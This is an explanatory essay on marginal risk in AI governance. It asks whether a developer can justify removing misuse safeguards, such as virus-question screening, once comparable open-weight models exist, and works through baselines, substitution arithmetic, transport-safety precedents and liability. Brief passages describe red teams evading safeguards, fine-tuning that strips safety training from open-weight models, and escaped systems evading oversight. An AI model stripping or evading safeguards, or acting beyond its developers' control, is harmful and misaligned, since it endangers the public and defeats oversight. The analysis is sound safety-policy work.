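# Marginal risk and AI safeguards when comparable models are already available

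## What marginal risk means and why the baseline matters

Marginal risk is how much a given AI model, or a decision about one, changes risk compared with a stated baseline without it. Developers use it to help decide whether to release a model and how heavily to protect it against misuse. Much of the disagreement about marginal risk is over which baseline to use. If a developer includes models that others have already released in the baseline, its own precautions may appear to prevent very little.

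Suppose a company's chat assistant declines detailed questions about growing and modifying dangerous viruses. The restriction gets in the way of vaccine researchers and students, and the company pays for the software that screens each conversation. Another developer then publishes a model that anyone can download, and the company's testers find that it answers the same questions about as well as the company's own model would without the screening. Someone at the company proposes switching the screening off, arguing that it annoys honest users and stops nobody, because people with bad intentions can use the downloadable model. Whether this argument is right depends on how much risk the screening still removes now that the other model is available, and on how well anyone can estimate that amount.

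The screening is a safeguard, a measure that stops or hinders harmful use of a model. Other safeguards include training a model to refuse certain requests, monitoring accounts and restricting access. The downloadable alternative is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can obtain, run and modify its weights, the trained numbers that determine its output. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that a developer cannot recall weights once they are public and by default does not see what people do with them. Users can also retrain such a model until it no longer refuses requests.

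Leading developers tie their safeguards to capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a company's policy requires stronger protection. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes the usual procedure in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks*. When a model crosses a threshold, such as doctoral-level proficiency in biology, the company judges whether the model is acceptable to deploy with safeguards in place. Part of the evidence is uplift, which is how much using the model improves a person's performance on a harmful task or a harmless proxy for one.

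### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the total. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, draw on an international safety standard that defines risk by the probability and the severity of harm to people. In the virus case, the absolute risk covers every route to a deliberate outbreak, with or without AI. Marginal risk is a subtraction:

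marginal risk = risk with the model or decision − risk at the baseline

Marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline, as an example with invented figures shows. Without modern AI, the yearly chance of a serious biological attack is 5 in 1,000. Once the downloadable model is out, the chance is 8 in 1,000 if the company keeps its screening. If the company switches the screening off, the absolute risk rises to 8.5 in 1,000. The marginal risk is then 0.5 in 1,000 compared with the day before the switch, or 3.5 in 1,000 compared with a world without modern AI, and both figures are correct.

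Assessors generally find marginal risk easier to measure than absolute risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains that catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context, so there is little experience from which to estimate their absolute probability, but a comparison can be informative even when that probability is unknown. For example, a researcher can give one group a model and another group only a search engine, set both the same task, and compare the results.

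This advantage is smaller than it looks. Suppose that expected harm equals the number of attempts, times the chance of success, times the damage per success. A trial may find that a model raises the chance of success from 2% to 3% without measuring the other two quantities, but calculating marginal risk requires all three. With ten attempts a year, the extra percentage point means one additional success every ten years; with one attempt a century, it means one every ten thousand years. A decision about safeguards needs this absolute increase in harm, which a comparative test alone doesn't provide. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) generally favours marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, but it makes the related point that assessors should express the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark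 attacks.

In more ordinary uses of AI, the baseline is at least obvious. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) considers an organisation that wants to replace an existing process with an AI system. The organisation often can't score either one against true outcomes, because these arrive late, are too expensive to establish or never become known, and people may have deemed the old process safe by convention. The framework therefore assesses marginal risk without ground truth, and the old process is the natural baseline. A general-purpose model replaces no single process, so somebody has to choose the baseline.

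### The possible baselines

One possible baseline is a world without AI. The reference person has search engines, textbooks and perhaps helpful colleagues, and the whole gain from using a model counts toward marginal risk. Williams and colleagues also list a "human baseline", which compares the model's own performance on specific tasks with that of people. This measures what the model can do, which may be much more than an unskilled user can get it to do.

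A second possible baseline is the world as it was at a fixed past date, usually 2023. People often treat 2023 as a stand-in for a world without AI, although chatbots were already in wide use by then. Because the date is fixed, assessments made years apart remain comparable. But as time passes, the baseline becomes less like the world in which the developer makes its decisions.

A developer can also compare a new model with its predecessor. This is the most convenient comparison because the company has full access to both models and can run identical tests. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, it used an earlier version as the baseline. But a small increase in risk over the predecessor is reassuring only if the predecessor's risk was acceptable, and the baseline changes with every release.

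The last candidate baseline, and the one used in the virus case, is a competitor's model. Using it requires knowing what that model can do and how well its safeguards hold. The developer can download and test an open-weight model, but for a closed one it may have to rely on published claims, which Williams and colleagues warn can be incomplete or exaggerated.

A baseline of "models already available" is still open to interpretation. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* raises the question of whether it includes the company's own earlier models or only those of its competitors, and whether it may include models that competitors are expected to release. The last option is the most troubling. If each company counts the models it expects from its rivals, each can behave recklessly partly because it predicts that the others will, which helps make the prediction come true.

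The right baseline depends on the question. The world as it stands is the right comparison for judging what changes if the company switches its screening off, and in the invented example that change was 0.5 in 1,000. Holding the company responsible for the full 3.5 would include 3 in 1,000 that its decision cannot affect. But the 0.5 is almost useless for judging whether AI development as a whole has made biological attack too likely. If a developer reports "low marginal risk" without naming the baseline, readers can't tell which question it has answered.

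### From open models to competitors' models

The term entered the AI debate as a way to think about open release. Bommasani, Kapoor and co-authors proposed it in a policy brief, *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*. Foundation models are large general models on which others build applications. According to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the brief suggested judging open foundation models relative to closed models or existing technologies. The longer paper by Kapoor and colleagues followed in February 2024, while the US government was preparing a report on the benefits and risks of openly available weights.

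Their complaint was that researchers kept demonstrating what open models could do without asking what difference it made. One group had shown that an open language model could produce accurate information about pandemic-causing pathogens. The same information was on the internet. The demonstration was sound, but it did not establish that the model had added any risk. Kapoor and colleagues proposed that an analysis of misuse should go through six steps:

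1. Identify the threat, including how the misuse would work, who would attempt it and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without open models, from spam filters to criminal law.
4. Present evidence of the marginal risk, i.e. what open models add once both of these are taken into account.
5. Ask how easily society can defend against the addition, allowing for new defences and for defensive uses of AI.
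6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They then checked seven earlier studies, one for each of seven kinds of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They claimed that those studies could not, on their own, show an increase in risk to society, but did not call them flawed.

Two worked examples came out differently. For automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, they rated the marginal risk of open models as low. Attackers had long had "fuzzing" tools, which search for flaws automatically, and defenders could use the same tools to find and patch them. Closed models were also a weak point of comparison, because a developer cannot easily tell a criminal's search for vulnerabilities from a security engineer's. The rating applies to the models of early 2024 and rests on a stated assumption that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence.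 By April 2026, Ziosi and colleagues were listing sophisticated offensive cyber capabilities among the security threats that frontier AI worsens, so the rating needs reassessing before anyone relies on it.

The other example was sexual imagery of real people made without their consent. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be considerable, even though Photoshop had made such images possible for many years and simpler face-swapping tools had become popular. Once someone had adapted an open model to depict a specific person, people without any expertise could use it, and many of the models ran on a phone or laptop. There were already documented cases of harm. This example matters for the company with the virus screening, because an alternative that can produce the same output may still leave a large marginal risk if the new tool requires much less skill.

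The framework's creators acknowledge three limits. It provides no way to weigh the benefits of release against the risk, it covers only dangers that have already been identified, and it can identify a need for coordination between companies but can't bring that coordination about.

AI companies later applied the idea to one another. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy let the company loosen its restrictions in response to a reckless rival only in an extreme emergency. Anthropic adopted a broader provision in October 2024, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind added their own versions in 2025. By October 2025, Williams and colleagues had counted thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks, at least six of which referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors.

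Kapoor and his co-authors used closed models, with whatever safeguards they had, as one reference point for judging the risk of open ones. Better safeguards on closed models therefore make an open release look worse. A company reverses the comparison when it judges its own protected model against a poorly protected rival, because the rival's weakness makes the company's safeguards look unnecessary. The calculation is the same, but each drop in a rival's standards now gives the company a reason to lower its own.

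### Baselines that move

Alaga and Chen (2025) named the two main baselines in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the available models that enable the most risk. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline applied. They worry that a shift towards post-AI baselines could make the risk added by each model appear acceptable while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable.

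Another invented example illustrates the worry. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious attack is 5 in 1,000 before the first of ten releases, and each release adds 1 in 1,000.

| Release | Risk before | Risk after | Increase over latest baseline | Same increase in per cent | Increase over original baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5 | 6 | 1 | 20% | 1 |
| 2nd | 6 | 7 | 1 | 17% | 2 |
| 5th | 9 | 10 | 1 | 11% | 5 |
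| 10th | 14 | 15 | 1 | 7% | 10 |

Suppose risk starts at five points and ten developers each release a model that adds one more. If the rule permits an increase of up to one point over the latest baseline, all ten releases pass and the risk triples. If it permits up to five points over the original baseline, the sixth release fails. Developers who report percentages will seem to be improving, because one point is a 20% increase for the first release and a 7% increase for the tenth. If measurement error prevents tests from detecting differences smaller than two points, all ten developers can honestly report that they found no increase.

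The example assumes that the increments add up and that nothing lowers the total risk, but either assumption could be wrong. If two models offer the same help, the second may add less risk than the first, and vaccines or better screening of DNA orders could lower the total in the meantime. The ten-point sum therefore illustrates how a rule can fail and is not a prediction about actual releases. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. The last recommendation is the most demanding because no single developer controls the total risk.

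The Frontier Model Forum calls the same phenomenon "risk creep" and weighs it against the drawbacks of a static baseline. A baseline fixed at a date such as 2023 gives consistency and a clear benchmark. But it could handicap a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards, and the Forum doubts that companies could sustain it without industry-wide or international standards. It also ignores changes in the threat that have nothing to do with AI. A moving baseline responds to such changes, but it lets small increases in risk compound, and a single irresponsible release shifts the reference point for everyone. The Forum's members would bear the commercial cost of a fixed standard, so its doubts are not impartial, though it is not obvious that anyone is safer when a careful company loses its users to a careless one.

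Policies can combine the two. According to the Frontier Model Forum, as of June 2025 Anthropic measured a model's risk before safeguards against a fixed 2023 baseline and applied its provision on competitors later, when deciding which safeguards to require. Under such a policy, a dangerous capability still appears in the assessment, but the response to it can become weaker. The Forum treats the choice of baseline as unresolved. It suggests one possible approach, in which developers commit to standards at least as stringent as the ecosystem's current baseline and share enough information about their safeguards for others to check. That would stop a company from falling below its peers but would not stop the peers from declining together, which Williams and colleagues compare to a frog in slowly heating water.

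### The transport rule GAMAB

Relative safety standards are much older than the debate about marginal risk in AI. The European transport principle GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Williams and colleagues cite it as a precedent for marginal risk, but observe that companies in other industries rarely measure themselves against competitors in the way AI developers propose. They say an aviation company could hardly persuade its regulator to let it relax its precautions because a competitor had caused more deaths.

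French law contains a closely related principle, GAME, or "globally at least equivalent". An earlier edition of the guide by STRMTG, the French state's technical service for ski lifts and guided transport, traces the requirement to a decree of May 2003. The agency also publishes a *GAME Implementation guide for automated road transport systems (ARTS)*. The current guide for trams and metros, STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), shows how much such a rule must specify to make a comparison meaningful. State inspectors must accept the reference system, which must have run for at least two years without an accident or near-accident that revealed a safety defect. A new system cannot open merely because it is equivalent to an unsatisfactory one. Builders must also take account of advances in technical standards since the reference system entered service, so the required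 level of safety tends to rise over time.

The guide also addresses an argument like the developer's. A new tram line draws people out of cars, and since road travel is more dangerous, its promoters might use the lives saved to justify a less safe tram. STRMTG excludes this shift from the calculation because, in its view, counting it would inevitably lower safety standards. Promoters also may not offset a higher risk of collective accidents, such as derailments or fires, with a lower risk of individual ones.

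van Veen (2014), in *Is it safe enough?*, describes the premise on which European railway assessment rests: the current situation is safe, and the task is to judge an alteration to it. Comparison with a similar system is one of three ways of showing that a risk is acceptable. The others are compliance with codes of practice and an explicit estimate, and for the estimate the rules supply a number. If the failure of a technical system could lead directly to catastrophe, a rate of at most one failure per billion operating hours needs no further reduction. An engineer who lacks a suitable reference system can fall back on that figure. AI developers have turned to comparison largely because they cannot produce a reliable estimate of this kind, and the model they propose to compare with may be one that nobody has shown to be safe. Under the French rule, the downloadable model in the virus case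 would not qualify as a reference at all.

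## The argument step by step, and the conditions it needs

The argument against keeping a safeguard once alternatives exist has three premises: an alternative model gives about as much help with the harmful task, its protection is weaker or removable by its users, and the people the safeguard blocks will switch to it. If all three are true, the safeguard changes which model offenders use but not how often they succeed. Because safeguards also have drawbacks, the company should then drop this one.

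*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint publication of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, likewise argues that openly releasing a model adds very little risk if the model only repeats what people can already get cheaply elsewhere. This argument depends on counterfactual availability, which is how far a person blocked by one model could and would get equivalent help from another. Anyone may download a very large open-weight model, but it is no substitute for a person who lacks the hardware to run it or has never heard of it.

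A company can test the first two premises on the models themselves. The second is easiest to establish for open-weight alternatives. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training, and that an attacker can get the model to write those examples itself. Both premises are harder to check for closed rivals. Williams and colleagues point out that companies keep some protections confidential, that a model's behaviour may not reveal all of them, and that companies seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring even their own. Capability is also hard to assess. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections while it was still working out whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them.

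The third premise is about people, so testing a model cannot establish it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the counterfactual risk of open-weight models, compared with closed ones, as still unclear.

### An illustrative model

A simple model shows how the premises combine. All its figures are invented. Let p_own be the chance that an attempt at serious harm succeeds with the company's model when nothing restricts it, p_alt the chance with the best alternative, and p_none the chance with neither. Let s be the substitution share, the fraction of blocked users who go on to use the alternative. A perfect safeguard then averts, per attempt:

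p_own − [s × p_alt + (1 − s) × p_none]

The term in square brackets is the success rate when the safeguard blocks everyone. Some people switch to the alternative and succeed at its rate, and the others continue without a model.

Suppose there are 1,000 attempts, and the chance of success is 1.0% with the developer's own model (p_own), 0.8% with the alternative (p_alt) and 0.2% with neither (p_none). Without the safeguard, ten attempts succeed. With it, 70% of the attempts switch to the alternative (s = 0.7). Of these 700 attempts, 5.6 succeed on average, as do 0.6 of the 300 that use neither model. The safeguard therefore prevents 3.8 successes. It would prevent eight if no alternative existed, so the alternative reduces its benefit by a little over half.

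Of the remaining 3.8 averted successes, 1.4 come from the 700 who switch to a slightly worse tool. This quality gap lowers their success rate by 0.2 percentage points. The other 2.4 come from the 300 who do not switch because of friction, meaning the knowledge, money, time and effort needed to find, run and use an alternative.

The number of successes averted per 1,000 attempts varies with both quantities:

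| Substitution share | Alternative succeeds 0.5% of the time | 0.8% | 1.0% (equal to the company's model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.7 | 5.9 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| 1.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 0 |

The safeguard's value is zero in only one cell of the table, where every blocked user switches to an alternative that is just as good. A company that shows only that the alternative is equally capable has established that it is in the right-hand column, but it still has to show how many blocked users switch, which determines the row. The value can also fall below zero if the safeguard pushes people who would have settled for the company's model towards a better one.

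Averages can hide a good deal. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a mathematical comparison of ways to release a model, separates sophisticated adversaries from opportunistic ones. The sophisticated can steal a model, copy one or find a foreign equivalent. The opportunistic mostly act when access is easy. Dividing the 1,000 attempts between two such groups, again with invented figures, changes the result:

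| Group | Attempts | Success with own model | With alternative | With neither | Share who switch | Successes averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated | 100 | 5.5% | 5.3% | 1.1% | all | 0.2 |
| Opportunistic | 900 | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.1% | two-thirds | 2.4 |
| Together | 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 70% | 2.6 |

The bottom row has the same averages as before, but the safeguard now averts 2.6 successes instead of 3.8. An estimate based on averages overstates the safeguard's effect because the people most likely to succeed are also the most likely to switch. Almost all of the 2.6 averted successes come from stopping opportunists. If sophisticated attackers also do more damage per success, the safeguard prevents an even smaller share of the total harm.

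Substitution also takes time. In Commey's model, each kind of actor waits a random period before obtaining an adequate substitute. In his illustrative baseline, the average wait for sophisticated adversaries is just over a year. At that rate, about 61% of them would have a substitute after one year and 85% after two. A value for s therefore means little unless the assessor states the period it covers.

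### Leaky safeguards and new attempts

Real safeguards let some people through. If this one stops 90% of attempts and the rest proceed as if it were not there, it averts 90% of 3.8, or about 3.4. A safeguard that stops half averts 1.9. A safeguard loses part of its value when some attempts get past it and when people who are stopped can use an alternative, and both can happen at once.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) treats leaky safeguards more realistically, as a source of delay. The developer pays a "red team" to get around its safeguards, records how long the team needs to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests, and adds this time to the length of an offender's project. For example, if a novice with an unrestricted model would reach a certain chance of success after 20 weeks, and evading the safeguards takes ten weeks,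 the novice now needs 30 weeks to reach the same chance. Experts estimate how long novices would persist, and combining that estimate with the slower schedule gives an average chance of success. The developer multiplies this by the number of attempts per year and the damage from each success to get the yearly risk, then subtracts the risk in a scenario where it deploys no assistant to find its model's contribution. To apply this method when an unprotected rival exists, an assessor would have to raise the chance of success in the no-deployment scenario for everyone who would use the rival.

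If evading a safeguard takes time, an alternative model limits how long the safeguard can delay an offender. Suppose an offender could set up an equally good open-weight model in two weeks. If he knows this, he will not spend ten weeks evading the company's safeguards, and making evasion take 50 weeks would not delay him more. Making evasion take longer than two weeks only affects people who don't know about the alternative or can't use it.

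Both calculations hold the number of attempts fixed, which Clymer and colleagues list among the assumptions of their model. But easy access may lead people to make attempts they otherwise wouldn't. If removing the safeguard raises the number of attempts from 1,000 to 1,100, there are 11 successes without it and 6.2 with it, so the safeguard averts 4.8 successes rather than 3.8. Even in the zero cell of the table, where everyone switches to an equally good model, the safeguard would avert one success for every hundred attempts it discourages. Commey includes this effect by letting the number of opportunistic adversaries grow as public access becomes easier.

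### Adding a model and removing its safeguards

The risk a company adds by releasing a model differs from the risk it adds by removing the safeguards from a model already in use. Discussions of marginal risk often treat the two as the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), for example, defines the marginal risk of open-weight models as the risk their release adds to what already exists, whereas the company in the virus case wants to know how much risk it would add by removing safeguards.

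In the worked example, if the company never releases its model, 700 people use the alternative, 300 use nothing, and 6.2 attempts succeed. If it releases the model with a safeguard that stops 90% of attempts, about 6.6 succeed, an increase of 0.4. If it then removes the safeguard, ten succeed, a further increase of 3.4.

The company can truthfully report that its release added almost no risk. But that figure is small because the safeguard works, so it is not a reason to remove the safeguard. The risks of releasing the model with and without the safeguard are easy to confuse because both are marginal risks measured against the same post-AI baseline.

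For open-weight models, the distinction between deciding to release a model and deciding to remove its safeguards largely disappears, because a capable user can remove the safeguards as soon as the model is released. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend judging such a model by the most that a well-resourced actor could extract from it after modification. The distinction still applies to opportunists who would never modify the model.

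### Conditions for misuse risk to stay the same

Williams and colleagues set out three conditions under which misuse risk would stay the same if a company lowered its protections to a competitor's level. They assume the two models are equally capable, so these conditions are needed in addition to the first premise.

The argument holds only if bad actors know about the competitor's risky model. Williams and colleagues consider this questionable, since a model's dangerous abilities may not be public knowledge. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon may use the best-known assistant, even though a more obscure model would be more helpful. If the company behind the best-known assistant removes its safeguards, that person becomes more likely to succeed. In the illustrative model, this kind of ignorance lowers s.

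Switching must also be easy. Williams and colleagues think it probably is in most cases, but note that moving from a closed model to an open one can be relatively hard because of the computing power and technical work involved. The difficulty depends on who is switching. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who rely on tools and bypass methods that others have published; skilled developers with a single machine; professional teams that can retrain a model fully; and actors with resources comparable to an AI developer's. Running and adapting the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so they think the misuse risk from frontier open-weight models is concentrated among well-resourced actors.

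This friction may not last. A professional team can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model and publish the result. Ordinary users can then download the altered version without having to remove the safeguards themselves, though they still need the means to run it. A company that relies on an estimate of s should therefore expect s to rise, possibly all at once.

The last condition is that using two risky models together gives no extra benefit. Williams and colleagues think this is unlikely to hold, because models have different strengths and research has found that models can do more harm together than alone. The illustrative model leaves this possibility out. Suppose that two unrestricted models each give a 1.0% chance of success and everyone switches, so the formula gives the safeguard a value of zero. But if a person who has both succeeds 1.3% of the time, the safeguard averts three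 successes per 1,000 attempts, because removing it would give offenders the second model.

These ratings are judgements, not measurements, and Williams and colleagues do not present the list as exhaustive. The argument may also need a condition about monitoring. The example developer described by Clymer and colleagues bans accounts that repeatedly make suspicious requests and reports the worst cases to the authorities. Someone the police stop does not switch to another model, so removing this safeguard could increase risk even if every refused user would have switched. Refusals can also weaken monitoring, because someone who gives up on the company's assistant and runs an open-weight model at home is no longer visible to any developer. Whether it matters that the company loses this information depends on how often it would have noticed the person and acted.

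### Accidents and loss of control

The argument depends on people turning to another model when a safeguard blocks them, and they usually don't do this when the harm would be accidental. Someone whom a safeguard protects from dangerous health advice wasn't looking for dangerous advice, so they don't go to another model to find it.

Suppose the company has ten million users, and its assistant causes one serious accident a year per million users with safeguards and five without. Removing the safeguards raises the yearly total from 10 to 50. A rival with ten million users and no safeguards causes another 50, but the company's decision still adds 40. Williams and colleagues make this point about harms such as bad medical advice and "AI psychosis", where the total grows with the number of people exposed. They add that structural risks, which arise from how AI changes institutions and incentives,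 might also grow with each additional deployment.

Competition can support a weaker version of the argument. Strict safeguards may annoy users, and some will leave for the careless rival. If a million leave, the company's remaining users suffer nine accidents and those who left suffer five. The total of 14 is more than the ten if nobody left, but far fewer than the 50 without safeguards. As long as the rival's model is no more dangerous than the company's own would be without safeguards, losing users to it cannot make the safeguards harmful on balance.

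A second model also adds to the risk of loss of control, in which an AI system acts beyond its developers' ability to stop it. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of causing such an event. A second model of the same kind could roughly double that probability, to 1.99% if the two risks are independent. They also worry that several escaped systems could increase the danger by interacting, for example by exchanging code and strategies. That concern is more speculative, but the second model adds risk even without it. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than proprietary release. Their reason concerns how a model is released, and it does not imply that one more dangerous system adds no risk.

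A company might therefore have good reason to drop a filter on questions about viruses, but no good reason to drop protections against bad medical advice or against a model that evades oversight. A safeguard that serves several of these purposes needs a separate calculation for each.

### The case for removing a safeguard

Safeguards can be expensive. The set that Clymer and colleagues describe includes identity checks, classifiers that screen every request and answer, human review of serious incidents, payments to people who report ways around the protections, and updates every 24 hours. Red-teaming continues while the model is in use. All this takes staff and money and can delay a release. The classifiers also turn away people with legitimate reasons to ask, such as the vaccine researchers in the virus case. If a safeguard prevents no harm, these burdens bring no benefit, and the company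 could have spent the money on a protection that works. Williams and colleagues find the reasoning intuitive and note that costly protections may put a careful company at a competitive disadvantage.

The argument only needs the safeguard's value to be smaller than its cost, not exactly zero. Suppose the safeguard in the worked example costs $20 million over the period in which the 1,000 attempts take place. Without an alternative, it prevents eight successes and pays for itself if each would have done at least $2.5 million of damage. With the alternative, it prevents 3.8, and the break-even damage rises to about $5.3 million per success. This change makes no practical difference for a pandemic, but it could reverse the decision for a fraud scheme that typically nets a few million dollars. The argument is therefore strongest when the harm is moderate, an easy and equally good alternative exists,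 and the safeguard gets in the way of many honest users.

Some of those honest users are defenders. Commey considers a hostile state that already has an adequate substitute. Withholding a model from the public no longer limits what the state can do, but it may deprive the state's targets of a tool for protecting themselves. In his model, releasing the weights with default safeguards is then better than controlled access if

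yearly benefits + harm that defenders prevent − added opportunistic misuse > discount rate × one-time cost of release

The argument includes a one-time harm because nobody can recall a published model. If that harm is modest and there are few opportunists, the restriction does more harm than good.

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, adds that a model's own safeguards are only one layer of protection. Banks can block transactions, security companies can fix vulnerabilities, and suppliers can control the materials for weapons, whichever model an offender uses. The commentary also warns that keeping the best models closed would leave users dependent on a few firms whose systems they cannot inspect or adapt. But it acknowledges that access restrictions and filters at OpenAI and Anthropic measurably lower several kinds of risk.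 It also relies on the claim that the best models of August 2025 gave bad actors only negligible advantages, and that claim would need new evidence for any later model.

Neither source shows that safeguards become worthless once determined people can get round them. Commey's model is built to take substitution seriously and assumes that sophisticated adversaries easily strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, yet the safeguards can still be worth having. In his baseline, they deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and reduce the AI model's value to defenders by 13%. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, open release with default safeguards was the best policy in 43.6% and open release with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. Those shares are not probabilities, and they depend on the ranges he chose. With wider ranges, minimal restriction is best in 10.6% of cases.

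Williams and colleagues observe that a reputation for safety can attract customers, partners and staff, and that early precautions can prepare a company for later regulation. A developer that counts only what it spends on safeguards will therefore overstate how much it would save by removing them.

### Objections to reasoning at the margin

David Krueger, an AI safety researcher who writes the newsletter *The Real AI*, rejects marginal risk as a standard for AI developers. He imagines a biology laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. If its managers learn that another laboratory is just as careless, their own conduct is still unacceptable.

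The verdict is right, but a marginal calculation also reaches it. The two laboratories' accidents do not replace each other, so the second laboratory raises the monthly chance of an accident from 1% to 1.99%, a marginal risk of almost 1%. The example works against anyone who applies the substitution argument to accidents. To resemble misuse, it would need thieves who try the other laboratory when they find one locked. The value of the lock would then depend on how many thieves went to the other laboratory, and the answer would no longer be obvious.

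Krueger also objects that each developer's share of the risk is too large. There are only about three to ten leading developers, so on a simple view each contributes between a tenth and a third of the total risk, and even a tenth of a risk of human extinction is unacceptable.

A counterexample shows why the simple division can fail. Suppose that three developers each have an independent 80% chance of building a system powerful enough to kill everyone. The first to build one determines the outcome, and each has only a 10% chance of making its system safe. The chance that at least one developer builds such a system is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, and 90% of those cases end in disaster, so the total risk is 89.28%. With two developers the risk is 86.4%, and with one it is 72%. The third developer therefore adds 2.88 percentage points, far less than a third of the total. Krueger accepted the correction.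 He noted that the simple division is more accurate when the risks are small, and that developers' risks are correlated because they use similar technology, which is another reason the division can overstate the marginal risk.

His point about small risks matters because companies that use the argument do not usually claim to be running an 80% chance of catastrophe. If each of three developers independently carries a 1% risk, the total risk is 2.97%, and the third developer adds 0.98 percentage points, almost exactly a third of the total. A developer's marginal contribution becomes negligible only when its rivals have already made disaster nearly certain.

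Each of the three developers in the example can also regard itself as the third and truthfully say that stopping alone would lower the risk by only 2.88 points. These three reductions add up to 8.64 points, but stopping together would remove the whole 89.28. The calculation takes the other developers' behaviour as given, so it leaves out coordination, the most valuable option. Krueger makes this objection himself, and it still holds after his arithmetic is corrected. His complaint that a company can stay within any limit on marginal risk by taking smaller steps is a version of the problem of accumulating increases.

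Another possible reply is that developers justify their work by the belief that their participation improves the odds, not by its low marginal risk. In the same example, if the third developer had a 50% chance of making its system safe instead of 10%, its entry would reduce the total risk from 86.4% to about 76%. Krueger answers that he is criticizing the growing official role of marginal risk, not the motives of particular people. But if a company justifies its existence by being more careful than its rivals, it weakens that justification each time it lowers its safeguards to match theirs.

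### Responsibility for overdetermined harm

A harm is overdetermined when it has several causes and would still have happened if any single one had been absent. The marginal contribution of each cause is then zero, although together they are responsible for all of the harm.

Williams and colleagues use asbestos to illustrate the legal problem. A worker spends his career at five mines, each run by a different company. Exposure at any two of the mines is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer, and none of the companies protects him. Each can argue that its precautions would have made no difference, because the other four mines would have made him ill anyway. Under a "but-for" test, a defendant is liable only if the harm would not have occurred without its conduct, so all five might escape liability. Courts in some legal systems abandon the test in such cases and would hold every company liable.

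The comparison fits AI best when several models contributed to the harm. Williams and colleagues mention sexual images of a real person, made without consent, where more than one model may have played a part. In the virus case, however, the attacker may use only the company's assistant, and the downloadable model is just one he could have used instead. The company's defence is then weaker than that of the mines, because it relies on a harm that its rival never caused.

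A company that removes a safeguard may also struggle to claim later that the harm was unforeseeable, because it acknowledged the danger by installing the safeguard. Williams and colleagues regard liability as a real risk in principle but do not give a full legal analysis, and the outcome would vary between jurisdictions.

Liability can also change what companies do. In the asbestos example, the worker stays healthy only if at least four of the five mines protect him, so no mine achieves anything by acting alone. If each mine pays only for the harm that its own precautions would have prevented, none has a financial reason to start taking them. Courts can give all five that reason by holding each mine liable regardless of what the others do.

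## What company policies and laws accept as a baseline

Leading AI companies tend to judge whether a model is dangerous by comparing its abilities with a fixed baseline, usually the technology of a particular past year. When they choose safeguards, they may also consider what other developers have released since then. The argument that safeguards achieve little once alternatives exist applies when they make this second decision.

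Three documents show the pattern: version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025), version 3.4 of the same policy (effective 8 July 2026), and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025).

| Policy | What the company is judging | What it compares with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Whether a model significantly helps novices to make weapons of mass destruction | Online resources of 2023 |
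| Anthropic, May 2025 | Whether safeguards withstand attempts at misuse | "Other available tools", with no date |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Whether a model can replace the rare experts needed for new biological or chemical weapons | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Whether to go ahead although the industry's total risk is high | Risks that other AI systems pose "unavoidably" |
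| OpenAI, April 2025 | Whether a model meaningfully helps novices to create known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Whether a model is starting to speed up AI research | OpenAI's own researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Whether safeguards are sufficient | Other developers' current deployments |

Baselines fixed to a date do not change when a rival releases a model. OpenAI's 2021 baseline excludes ChatGPT and everything after it, so all the help a novice gets from a modern chatbot counts toward the threshold. Anthropic conceded in 2025 that comparing with 2023 is hard in practice, but kept that baseline to see how much risk the current generation of models creates.

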